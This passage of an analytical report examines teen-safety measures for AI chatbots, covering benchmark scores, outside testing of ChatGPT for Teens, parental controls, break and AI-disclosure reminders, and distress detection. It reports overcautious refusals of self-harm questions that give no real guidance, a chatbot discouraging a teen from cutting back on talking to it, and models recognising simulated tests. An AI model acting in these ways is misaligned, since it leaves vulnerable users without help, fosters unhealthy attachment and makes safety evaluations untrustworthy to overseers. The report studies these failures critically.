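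CAREBench does not penalise unnecessary refusals. A program that answered every prompt with a one-sentence apology passed 99.9% of the time, including on prompts from children in despair. KIDBench counts such replies as failures, and found that 84% of answers about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance when the question contained no clue to the user's age. A developer who trained a teen mode only to score well on CAREBench could produce an assistant that avoids direct harm without helping anyone.

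### OpenAI's own under-18 scores

OpenAI published its first scores for under-18s in August 2026. They use a measure called not_unsafe, which here is the share of answers that do not break the company's policy for teens on deliberately hard test cases. The table compares ChatGPT's previous default model with the two that replaced it.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
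|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's responses violated the teen policy in about one in 77 hard cases on self-harm but nearly one in five on eating disorders. The eating-disorder score had risen by 17 percentage points, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the new and old models. A change that large would normally be significant unless there were few test cases, and OpenAI doesn't report how many there were.

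OpenAI selected difficult cases, many of them drawn from real conversations, so the scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Suppose teenagers have 1,000 conversations about food, and ten are as hard as the test cases. If the model fails in 19% of those ten and almost never in the rest, about two conversations in 1,000 will go wrong. Outsiders don't know what share of real conversations are this hard, so they can't convert the score into a failure rate. The average could also understate the risk for some teenagers. A girl with an eating disorder probably asks hard questions much more often than her classmates, so her risk may be closer to 19% than to 0.2%.

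OpenAI tested the models without the product's additional safeguards, so filters may catch some of the failures. But a model can earn a perfect not_unsafe score by refusing, and it can do well on single answers but worse over a long conversation. In a separate test with simulated users, not specific to teens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, significantly below its predecessor's 0.967, although OpenAI saw no matching decline in live use.

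Less detail is available about newer models. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, states that the model applies the limits for under-18s more consistently and refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. The statement doesn't give the size of either improvement.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests

On 7 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute published the fullest outside examination of ChatGPT for Teens. Its staff tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August, then repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September after confirming that the new mode was active. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. They rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work.

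Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting, and it refused to help hide an eating disorder from a parent. Clinicians judged much of the later crisis advice sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT limited violent roleplay less reliably, sometimes refusing to act out a scene and then acting it out in the next sentence.

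The Institute's main criticism concerns referrals. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT offered different kinds of help when those 201 prompts were sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Help in the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
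| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but it had missed nearly as many before. The three-point fall amounts to about six replies, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines and the rise in encouragement to tell an adult are less likely to be chance. The Institute didn't count a trusted adult as a crisis resource, so in most of the missed referrals ChatGPT probably still encouraged the teen to talk to someone. That would satisfy much of what a school asks of its staff, except when the trusted adult is the problem or no suitable adult is awake.

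The averages combine conditions with very different results. After the launch, the share of replies that included hotlines fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, although the Institute's experts thought none of the questions called for them. A teen who keeps seeing irrelevant helplines may stop reading them.

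After the launch, only 13% of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, down from almost all of them before. The earlier questions often checked whether the teen was safe at that moment. The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade reading level to a tenth-grade one. In one conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory but still advised speaking to an adult.

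OpenAI's new rules on relationships had little visible effect. The Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and feelings on younger and older teens' accounts, and the replies were mostly the same as before, sometimes nearly word for word. When a tester mentioned that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged their concern, then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely when the risk was the teen's attachment to ChatGPT. CAREBench found the same weakness in GPT-5.5.

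### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The Institute's accounts received different replies in September than in July, but this doesn't show that the teen mode caused the difference because, as the Institute acknowledges, other things also changed. The largest known change came during its first round of testing, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August. Some of the "before" replies therefore probably came from the old model, and most of the "after" replies from a newer one. On one of OpenAI's health tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The new model may therefore account for some of the shortening that the Institute observed, and shorter replies have less room for a hotline.

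A better design would send the same prompts to teen and adult accounts on the same days. The model would be the more likely cause if hotlines disappeared from both, and the teen mode if they disappeared only from the teen accounts. For a parent choosing a product in October, though, the cause matters less than the result, because missing a quarter of warranted referrals is poor performance whether or not it was worse than in July.

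OpenAI disputes the findings, saying the tests do not reflect how its safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It also says its much larger data show that hotlines appeared more often to under-18s over the same period. Both results could be true. The company's total could rise because it placed more users in the teen version, or because ChatGPT gave more unneeded referrals like those for ADHD, even as fewer teens in real danger saw a hotline number. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of warranted cases in which ChatGPT gave a hotline number.

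The parental alerts are harder to judge. No alert arrived from the new parent-linked accounts, even after an hour of explicit discussion. OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts need several hours to finish linking. It also said that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't give the numbers. Writing for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says that alerts also failed well beyond that window.

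Those later failures are evidence against the feature, but they don't establish the Institute's explanation that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations. The Institute received only four alerts in all its testing, and they came from accounts that had been both linked and used for weeks, so the time since linking could also explain them. OpenAI's defence also reflects badly on the company. A parent who links an account because of a frightening evening would reasonably expect alerts to work that evening, and OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft.

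In the age test, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school, puberty and eventually an age of 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. OpenAI says its system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks. The test shows that a 13-year-old could spend a week in the adult version despite giving her age, but it was also too short to prove that the accounts would never have switched. OpenAI says it adds some content protections during the wait, though weaker ones than in the teen version, but the Institute saw no sign of a change.

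The Institute and OpenAI disagree partly about aims. The Institute counted it as a failure that teens could leave the tutoring mode during study hours set by a parent, but OpenAI says it wanted a flexible default after consulting teens and education experts.

ABC News reports that OpenAI is among the technology companies that help fund Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organisation. This funding could soften its verdicts, though this one was severe. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules, which may make its verdicts harsher. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct facts but had no say over the rating. The rating depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so a reader can accept the measurements and still disagree with the rating.

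### The costs of restriction

Most of these tests use prompts that call for caution, so they don't measure how often a restricted mode withholds something a teenager needs. A mode that refused to discuss sex would do well on many safety tests but would fail a 15-year-old who thinks she may be pregnant, or a boy who isn't sure whether what his coach did was abuse. Such a refusal does little harm to teenagers who can ask a parent, but much more to those who can't, perhaps because the parent is the abuser or would throw them out for being gay.

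Research on older web filters suggests that stricter settings can block much more health information while blocking only slightly more pornography. Caroline Richardson and colleagues (2002) tested the kind of filters used in schools and libraries on health sites and pornography. At the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87% of the pornography and 1.4% of the health sites. At the most restrictive, they blocked 91% of the pornography and 24% of the health sites. Language models understand context much better than those filters did, so they may avoid the worst of this trade-off. Developers could test this by asking ordinary questions about contraception, puberty and abuse from teen and adult accounts and having clinicians compare the answers.

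ChatGPT for Teens seems to have avoided a blanket ban on sensitive topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute found the chatbot's advice on puberty, coming out and family conflict generally suitable for teenagers. Meta's policy of sending teens elsewhere when they bring up self-harm or eating disorders carries a greater risk of making them feel rejected, especially if they have just found the courage to mention the problem.

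Restrictions can also drive teenagers to other services. Age checks on pornography moved many users to sites that ignored the law, and teenagers who are barred from an assistant or find it useless can easily switch to another. Models differed widely in CAREBench, which suggests that it matters which one they switch to. Claude Fable 5 did best in that test, but Anthropic bars minors from its own app. A lonely 16-year-old whom Anthropic correctly identifies as a minor and removes may move to an assistant that is several times more likely to encourage her to depend on it.

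This complicates the Institute's call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The Institute found serious faults when it tested the product, but it did not compare ChatGPT with whatever those teenagers would use instead. Exclusion could make them safer if most of them turned to parents, friends and search engines, but any who claimed to be adults would end up in the version with the fewest protections.

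## Parental controls, break reminders and reminders that the assistant is a machine

Restricted modes depend on classifying what a message is about, while other tools work without assessing content. They limit a teen's hours or the data an assistant keeps, suggest a break after a long session, or repeatedly remind users that they are talking to an AI. These tools can't misclassify a message, but several of them do nothing until a parent turns them on.

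### What linked accounts control

A parent and a teen set up ChatGPT's parental controls by linking their accounts. One sends an invitation and the other accepts. The parent can then change the teen's settings but can't read the teen's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teen can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and either person can unlink whenever they like. If the teen does, OpenAI notifies the parent.

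| Tool | Default for teens | What a parent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | On | Nothing |
| Cues that ChatGPT is an AI | On | Nothing |
| Safety alerts to a parent | On for linked accounts | Link the accounts |
| Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT at set times | Off | Link, then choose the hours |
| Memory of earlier conversations | On where available | Link, then turn it off |
| Use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models | On | Link, then turn it off |
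| Voice and image generation | On | Link, then turn them off |

If a parent links the accounts and changes nothing else, the parent gets alerts, but the teen's hours are not limited and OpenAI can still train its models on the teen's conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that teens without a linked parent have to set their own quiet hours.

Turning off memory may make it easier for a lonely teenager to stop using an assistant, but it has the same drawback for safeguarding as New York's limits on using what a minor said earlier.

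When the Institute's testers scheduled quiet hours, ChatGPT shut down as promised, but they found a way for a teen to evade the block. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, ran an earlier test with a simulated teen account in November 2025 and found that some controls took effect late. OpenAI still warns that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations.

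On Google, parents supervise the accounts of children under 13 through an app called Family Link, where they can switch Gemini off. The child can't opt out by declining an invitation, as a teenager can with ChatGPT.

### How many families use the controls

OpenAI has not published the number of linked accounts. Torney and Radesky asked for this figure when ChatGPT for Teens launched, and argued from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

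Figures from social media suggest that few families use parental controls. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that Snapchat had about 20 million US teenage users and that about 400,000 teen accounts, or 2%, were linked to a parent's. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Few of the parents using it had changed any settings.

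Parents report using device controls much more often. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, 51% of American parents said they used them on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on games consoles. Some parents probably overstate their use. But a parent often sets up a child's tablet before handing it over, whereas to link a chatbot account, the parent has to find the feature later and get a teenager to agree.

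Parents may worry more about chatbots than about Snapchat, so uptake of parental controls could be higher for chatbots. If uptake on ChatGPT only matched Instagram's in 2022, more than nine in ten teenage users would have no parent linked to their account.

### Restriction and discussion

Low uptake would matter less if the controls had little effect. Most of the research concerns television, games and social media, and it compares families who chose their own rules. Lijuan Chen and Jingyuan Shi's 2019 meta-analysis of such studies found that restriction was more strongly associated with children spending less time on media, while discussing media with children or using it together was more strongly associated with lower risk. The associations were small. Parents also tend to tighten the rules after something has gone wrong, which can make restriction look useless or even harmful when it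 isn't.

Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone later reviewed studies of parental control software. Some studies reported benefits, while others reported either no effect or new conflict between parents and children.

Project MYST, an internal Meta study with the University of Chicago, found that parental supervision, including time limits, had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use of social media, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026). Teenagers who had been through stressful events were also less able to regulate their own use. These details come from testimony in a lawsuit against social media companies, which is a poor source for judging the study's methods. Still, the second finding is a reason not to expect much from quiet hours that an unhappy teenager has to set alone.

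None of this research tests whether talking to a child about an assistant prevents harm, but it does suggest that asking what a teenager uses ChatGPT for is more useful than setting quiet hours. In OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media similarly called the controls a good starting point that works best alongside continuing conversations and clear family rules.

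Ambrose opposes time limits set by law but gives qualified praise to a bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, which would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications. Such a law would not help most children if as few parents used these controls as use those on social media. Meta, by contrast, has agreed after a major trial to turn on time caps and overnight blocks by default in its social media apps. Henry reports in *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?* that many of the experts consulted welcomed this change.

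### Break reminders and time limits

OpenAI began showing break reminders during long sessions in 2025. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced in July that teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT would see the reminders more often.

Break reminders were rare in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Across nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, testers saw two, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. None appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. The Institute infers that the reminders depend on the length of a single chat, not the total time a teen spends in the app. If so, a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could spend a whole evening on ChatGPT without seeing one.

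The assistant's replies can also work against a reminder. When testers asked whether they could talk all night, ChatGPT agreed and added that sleep is important.

No published trial appears to have measured whether break reminders or time limits change how people use a general-purpose assistant. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closest, with six designs that make users put in some effort of their own. But its aim was to reduce unthinking reliance on the answers, not to shorten sessions. The evidence on time comes from other products:

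- **Online slot machines.** Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, using 1.6 million gambling sessions in all. Among sessions that reached the message, 0.67% ended there when it was plain. A version that compared the player with others and corrected common false beliefs about gambling raised this to 1.39%.
- **TikTok.** In 2023 the company gave under-18s a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which teenagers could pass by entering a code. Internal documents that became public in a lawsuit by Kentucky showed that average use in a test had fallen from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.
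- **A delay before opening an app.** David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 people for six weeks as they used an app called one sec, which makes the user wait briefly and then offers to close the app they were opening. They accepted the offer 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. All of them had chosen to install one sec, and there was no comparison group.
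- **Limits people set for themselves.** Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Those who could set daily limits on their phones used social media and other tempting apps 22 minutes a day less over 12 weeks, a fall of 16%.
- **Compulsory limits on games.** In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no evidence that heavy gaming declined. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so a fall among minors could have gone unnoticed.

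A message that someone can dismiss in the middle of an absorbing activity seems to do very little, even when it is on by default. Limits work better when the person wants them or when they take effect before the activity starts. On this evidence, break reminders for teenagers look weak. Quiet hours agreed with a parent look more promising, though the agreement may matter as much as blocking access.

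Time spent is also a crude measure of harm from an assistant. OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so most would never see a reminder that appears after an hour and a half. Some of the people with the greatest need would see it, because assistants' answers about mental health tend to get worse in long conversations. A break that led a distressed teenager to start a new conversation the next morning might help even if total use stayed the same, but nobody has tested this either.

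### Reminders that the assistant is a machine

New York and California require some chatbots to repeat that they are not human. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a person, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before feelings develop.

The trial of AI companions described earlier, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), gives this idea some support. It found that the companion's effects on people's social lives varied with how human they took it to be. But the researchers assigned people to use a chatbot, not to see it as human, so something else about the people who saw it as more human could explain the link. The finding also doesn't show that a reminder would change how human the chatbot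 seems.

An experiment from July 2026 suggests that labelling a chatbot as AI may not make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Some saw no label. Others saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 with it. Any effect of the label on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than 5.2 points in either direction.

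The label probably failed because it added no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive purpose. The chatbot's effect on their opinions fell by about half, and they rated it about five points colder. One short political chat can't show how such notices would affect an attachment that has grown over months. But telling users that a product rewards long conversations, if that were true, might affect them more than telling them it is software.

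People who are attached to chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users whose conversations mattered to them emotionally even though they knew the partner was artificial. Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing this did not protect teenagers from guilt or grief. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* cites research showing how conversations with an AI can become personally meaningful to people who understand the technology.

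Two experiments, however, found that presenting a chatbot as human affects how people respond to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner whose replies came from either a person or a language model. Participants felt closer to the model than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. A smaller study, covered in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, found that people told a chatbot more when it was introduced as human, even though they knew it wasn't.

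So believing that a partner is an AI does affect closeness. Kleinert and colleagues' label changed what people believed, but ChatGPT users already know they are talking to an AI, so reminding them adds little. The smaller study suggests that a chatbot's manner can affect closeness whatever the user believes. If so, changing the assistant's own language would be more useful than adding a banner. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers asked ChatGPT what scared it, it described simulated fears in the first person, with a disclaimer at the start or end. A teenager could skip the disclaimer and remember the fears.

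### Whether reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that compulsory reminders could fail and even cause harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they reason that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or gossip about them. A reminder may therefore encourage them to confide more, which strengthens attachment. For isolated people, it may also emphasise that their only source of comfort is not a person. The researchers warn that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

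Some users do describe that sadness. While sharing personal difficulties, a participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was upset to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The account doesn't show that a reminder would have made this worse. The claim about confiding is also uncertain, since people in the smaller experiment told the chatbot more when it had a human introduction. The researchers base their case on studies of attachment and on individual deaths. Neither their case nor the laws rest on a trial that gave reminders to some isolated users and withheld them from others.

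In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo called for research into the wording and timing of reminders, but not for their abolition. A reminder during a homework session is unlikely to hurt anyone. In a conversation about loneliness, the assistant could instead mention its limits as part of a useful reply, by saying that it can't sit with the person tonight and asking who could.

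Young children are the best candidates for reminders, because many of them don't know what nearly all the British adults knew. The Scottish questionnaire on smart speakers suggested that the word "AI" alone may not help much, so a reminder should be concrete. A child can act on "I'm a computer program, I can't see you, and I can't come and help", particularly if the reminder ends by suggesting that the child talk to a grown-up. Researchers could test such wording fairly easily by asking children afterwards what the assistant can do and whom they would tell about a problem.

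### When there is no suitable parent

To use optional controls, a parent has to know they exist, open an account, persuade the teenager to link to it and choose sensible settings. A mother who works nights may never do all this, even though her son is alone with ChatGPT at two in the morning. For a teenager in care, it may be unclear which adult's account should be linked, and the link may lapse with each move.

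An abusive parent may be very willing to link accounts. The controls don't reveal conversations, but they let that parent cut off access at night, which may be the only time the teenager can safely look for help. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent is then notified, which could be dangerous. Alerts carry a similar risk.

Protections that are on by default for every teenager don't depend on anyone turning them on, but the ones ChatGPT has switched on for everyone, break reminders and reminders that it is an AI, have the weakest evidence. Overnight quiet hours that still allowed access to crisis support would be a stronger default. They would annoy a teenager with a good reason to be awake, and someone would have to decide who could change them when no parent is available.

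### Limits for adults at risk

Adults don't have parents setting limits on their use, and most would object to that kind of control. They can turn off an assistant's memory and use their phone's timers to restrict its app. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that such time limits can reduce use among ordinary adults who choose them. ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature lets an adult name someone OpenAI can notify about a serious concern involving suicide, but it doesn't limit use.

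A self-set limit is weakest when a person's judgement changes. Someone entering a manic episode may wake at midnight and remove the block they set the week before. In Britain, a free scheme called GAMSTOP partly solves this problem for gambling. It lets people exclude themselves from all licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. Assistants have no common scheme, although the trial in which people gave up AI showed that software can block many of them at once. A shorter, night-time version might suit someone with bipolar disorder, who could agree the hours with a friend or nurse while well. It would respect their right to decide, which a limit imposed by a relative might not.

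This would not work for everyone. An adult with a learning disability may want help setting the limit and a simple way to change it. Someone with dementia may forget that the assistant is a machine and be disappointed each time a reminder says so. Developers could test reminders with these users and their carers before scheduling them every few hours.

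## Recognising distress and disclosure in a conversation, and responding to it

Quiet hours and break reminders operate regardless of what a conversation is about, but to help someone who is considering suicide or describing abuse, a system has to work out what the person means. This matters most for adults at risk, because the protections for minors do not cover them.

### From a message to a human reviewer

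Suppose a man tells an assistant on Monday that he is sleeping badly. On Thursday he asks how to find a new home for his dog, and on Sunday he wants help wording a letter to his daughter. Each message is ordinary, but together they could mean that he is preparing to die.

The model writing the replies is the first safeguard. Its developer has trained it to respond to signs of distress, and because it receives the current conversation as input, it may connect the three requests if they all come in one chat. But it has also been trained to be useful, so it may polish the letter without responding to the distress.

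A risk classifier is a program, separate from the assistant's main model, that estimates whether content shows a particular danger. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. A small classifier in Anthropic's Claude app looks for suicidal thoughts or fiction centred on suicide, and triggers a banner offering helplines. The banner can appear even when the model's reply misses the danger.

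If the man opens a new chat each day, a system that examines one conversation at a time will not connect his requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. This suits danger that builds over weeks, but it requires the company to keep sensitive inferences about people who may only be sleeping badly. It could also conflict with New York's limits on using what minors said in earlier sessions.

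When a system detects possible distress, it can pass the conversation to a more careful model. In 2025 OpenAI routed conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By October it was sending many of these conversations instead to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had retrained to handle them. Routing helps only if the system detects the distress, and a sudden change of tone between models could unsettle someone who has just confided something.

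The last step is human review. OpenAI says trained reviewers are involved before it notifies a parent about possible serious self-harm. A reviewer may recognise that a message flagged by a classifier is a song lyric. But review takes time and requires a stranger to read a private conversation.

### What makes danger hard to recognise

People often hint at suicide or abuse without naming it, partly to see how the listener reacts. People also exaggerate, so it can be hard to tell from words alone who is in distress. A teenager who writes that homework is killing her is probably just annoyed, while one who adds "lol" to a remark about not being here next year may be serious. A teacher could also look at her face, which an assistant reading text can't see.

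Distress is even harder to recognise in fiction, because novelists write about suicide and so do people in despair who find it easier to give their thoughts to a character. A classifier that ignores stories will miss these people, but flagging every story will bother novelists. Better clues are details that match the user's own life, such as a character with the same job and the same recent divorce.

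Slang changes quickly, so a classifier trained on last year's conversations may not recognise this year's expressions. Classifiers may also miss distress in languages other than English, because developers usually have fewer training examples and fewer clinicians to check them. Distress also takes different forms across cultures, and some people describe headaches or tiredness where others would describe sadness. OpenAI publishes one score per subject, with no breakdown by language, so a good average could hide poor results in Bengali or Polish.

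A system can judge each message correctly and still miss risk that builds slowly, because no single message may justify an alarm. OpenAI now tests for this with conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the intent but typically no one message does. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did significantly better on these tests than its predecessor.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

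As an illustration, suppose 1,000,000 people use an assistant and 1,500 of them are in danger. This proportion (0.15%) matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,985 of the 998,500 people who are not in danger.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
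|---|---|---|
| People in danger flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People wrongly flagged | 9,985 | About 999 |
| Share of alerts that are true | About 12% | About 57% |

A detector that correctly classifies 99% of safe users can therefore be wrong in seven of every eight alerts. Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one without losing sensitivity requires a better detector, because raising the threshold alone lowers sensitivity.

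A second check makes alerts more reliable but misses more people in danger. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts from the first detector and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. They would pass on 1,215 people in danger and about 499 others, so about 71% of the confirmed alerts would be true. But the number of people in danger who are missed would rise from 150 to 285.

Reviewing every alert also takes a large staff. With a billion users, the detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about 2.3 million alerts. At five minutes per alert, about 4,900 full-time reviewers would need a week to check them all. The less accurate detector would require nearly 24,000 reviewers. A company is therefore likely to use another program to select the most serious alerts and send only those to people.

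As with age checks, errors accumulate when the system checks the same people repeatedly. If 0.1% of safe users received a false alert each week, about 5% would receive at least one in a year, assuming the errors were independent.

How much a false alert matters depends on what it triggers. If the assistant only asks a kind question, it may be acceptable for just 12% of alerts to be correct, because most people can answer and move on. If each alert triggers a call to a parent or the police, that rate would mean about seven unnecessary calls for each justified one. A sensible design would use a low threshold for changing the reply and a much higher one for telling somebody else.

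### OpenAI's tests of single replies

In October 2025 OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 from before and after it retrained the model for sensitive conversations. OpenAI used the same measure, not_unsafe, in its later scores for under-18s.

| Subject | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusion, psychosis or mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
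| Self-harm: stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The mental-health score improved most, but the test exaggerates the change somewhat. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, so the old model was bound to score poorly. Another language model graded the answers.

Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. This is a smaller improvement than the automated scores suggest, although the comparison was with a different model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 0.93 depends partly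 on whose judgement the automated grader follows.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how often GPT-5.6 Sol fails in ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, removed the last reply from each, and had the model write a new one. A program then labelled the new replies. An estimated 0.02% of them broke the mental-health policy, or 200,000 in every billion, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

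Some of those 200,000 may not be real failures. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages showed possible psychosis or mania, so the policy probably covers more than those conditions, or the program wrongly labelled some acceptable replies. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The base-rate problem therefore makes it harder to measure failures as well as to detect danger.

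### Simulated conversations

To test how its assistant behaves under prolonged pressure, which tests of single replies cannot show, OpenAI has another model play a distressed user. This simulated user reacts to each answer, so the conversation can develop in different directions. The simulated users are realistic but adversarial. The score is the share of all the assistant's messages that comply with policy.

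OpenAI published these results in August 2026, when it replaced ChatGPT's default model.

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

As the self-harm score fell between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of messages breaking the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. The two models scored almost the same on the single-reply test for self-harm (0.937 and 0.934), so a company that ran only that test would not have noticed the decline.

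A score for each message also understates the risk in a whole conversation. At a score of 0.901, a conversation with 20 replies would contain about two failures on average. If failures were independent, 88% of such conversations would contain at least one, compared with 49% at the earlier score. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true shares lower, but OpenAI did not publish them.

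OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no matching decline in live use, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. Real users are mostly less adversarial than simulated ones, so both results could be right. But dangerous conversations are rare, so a live trial would need to be very large to detect a change among the few people most at risk.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three subjects. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later in September, showed no significant change from their GPT-5.6 counterparts. How well a person is protected may therefore depend on which model their subscription includes.

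Another weakness of simulations is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 8.8% of tasks, up from 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models also recognise simulated crises, their scores could be too favourable.

### Why long conversations go wrong

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke its rules.

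In December 2025, Anthropic published the share of appropriate responses its models gave when tested on suicide and self-harm in three ways. The results depended heavily on the form of the test.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A simulated conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
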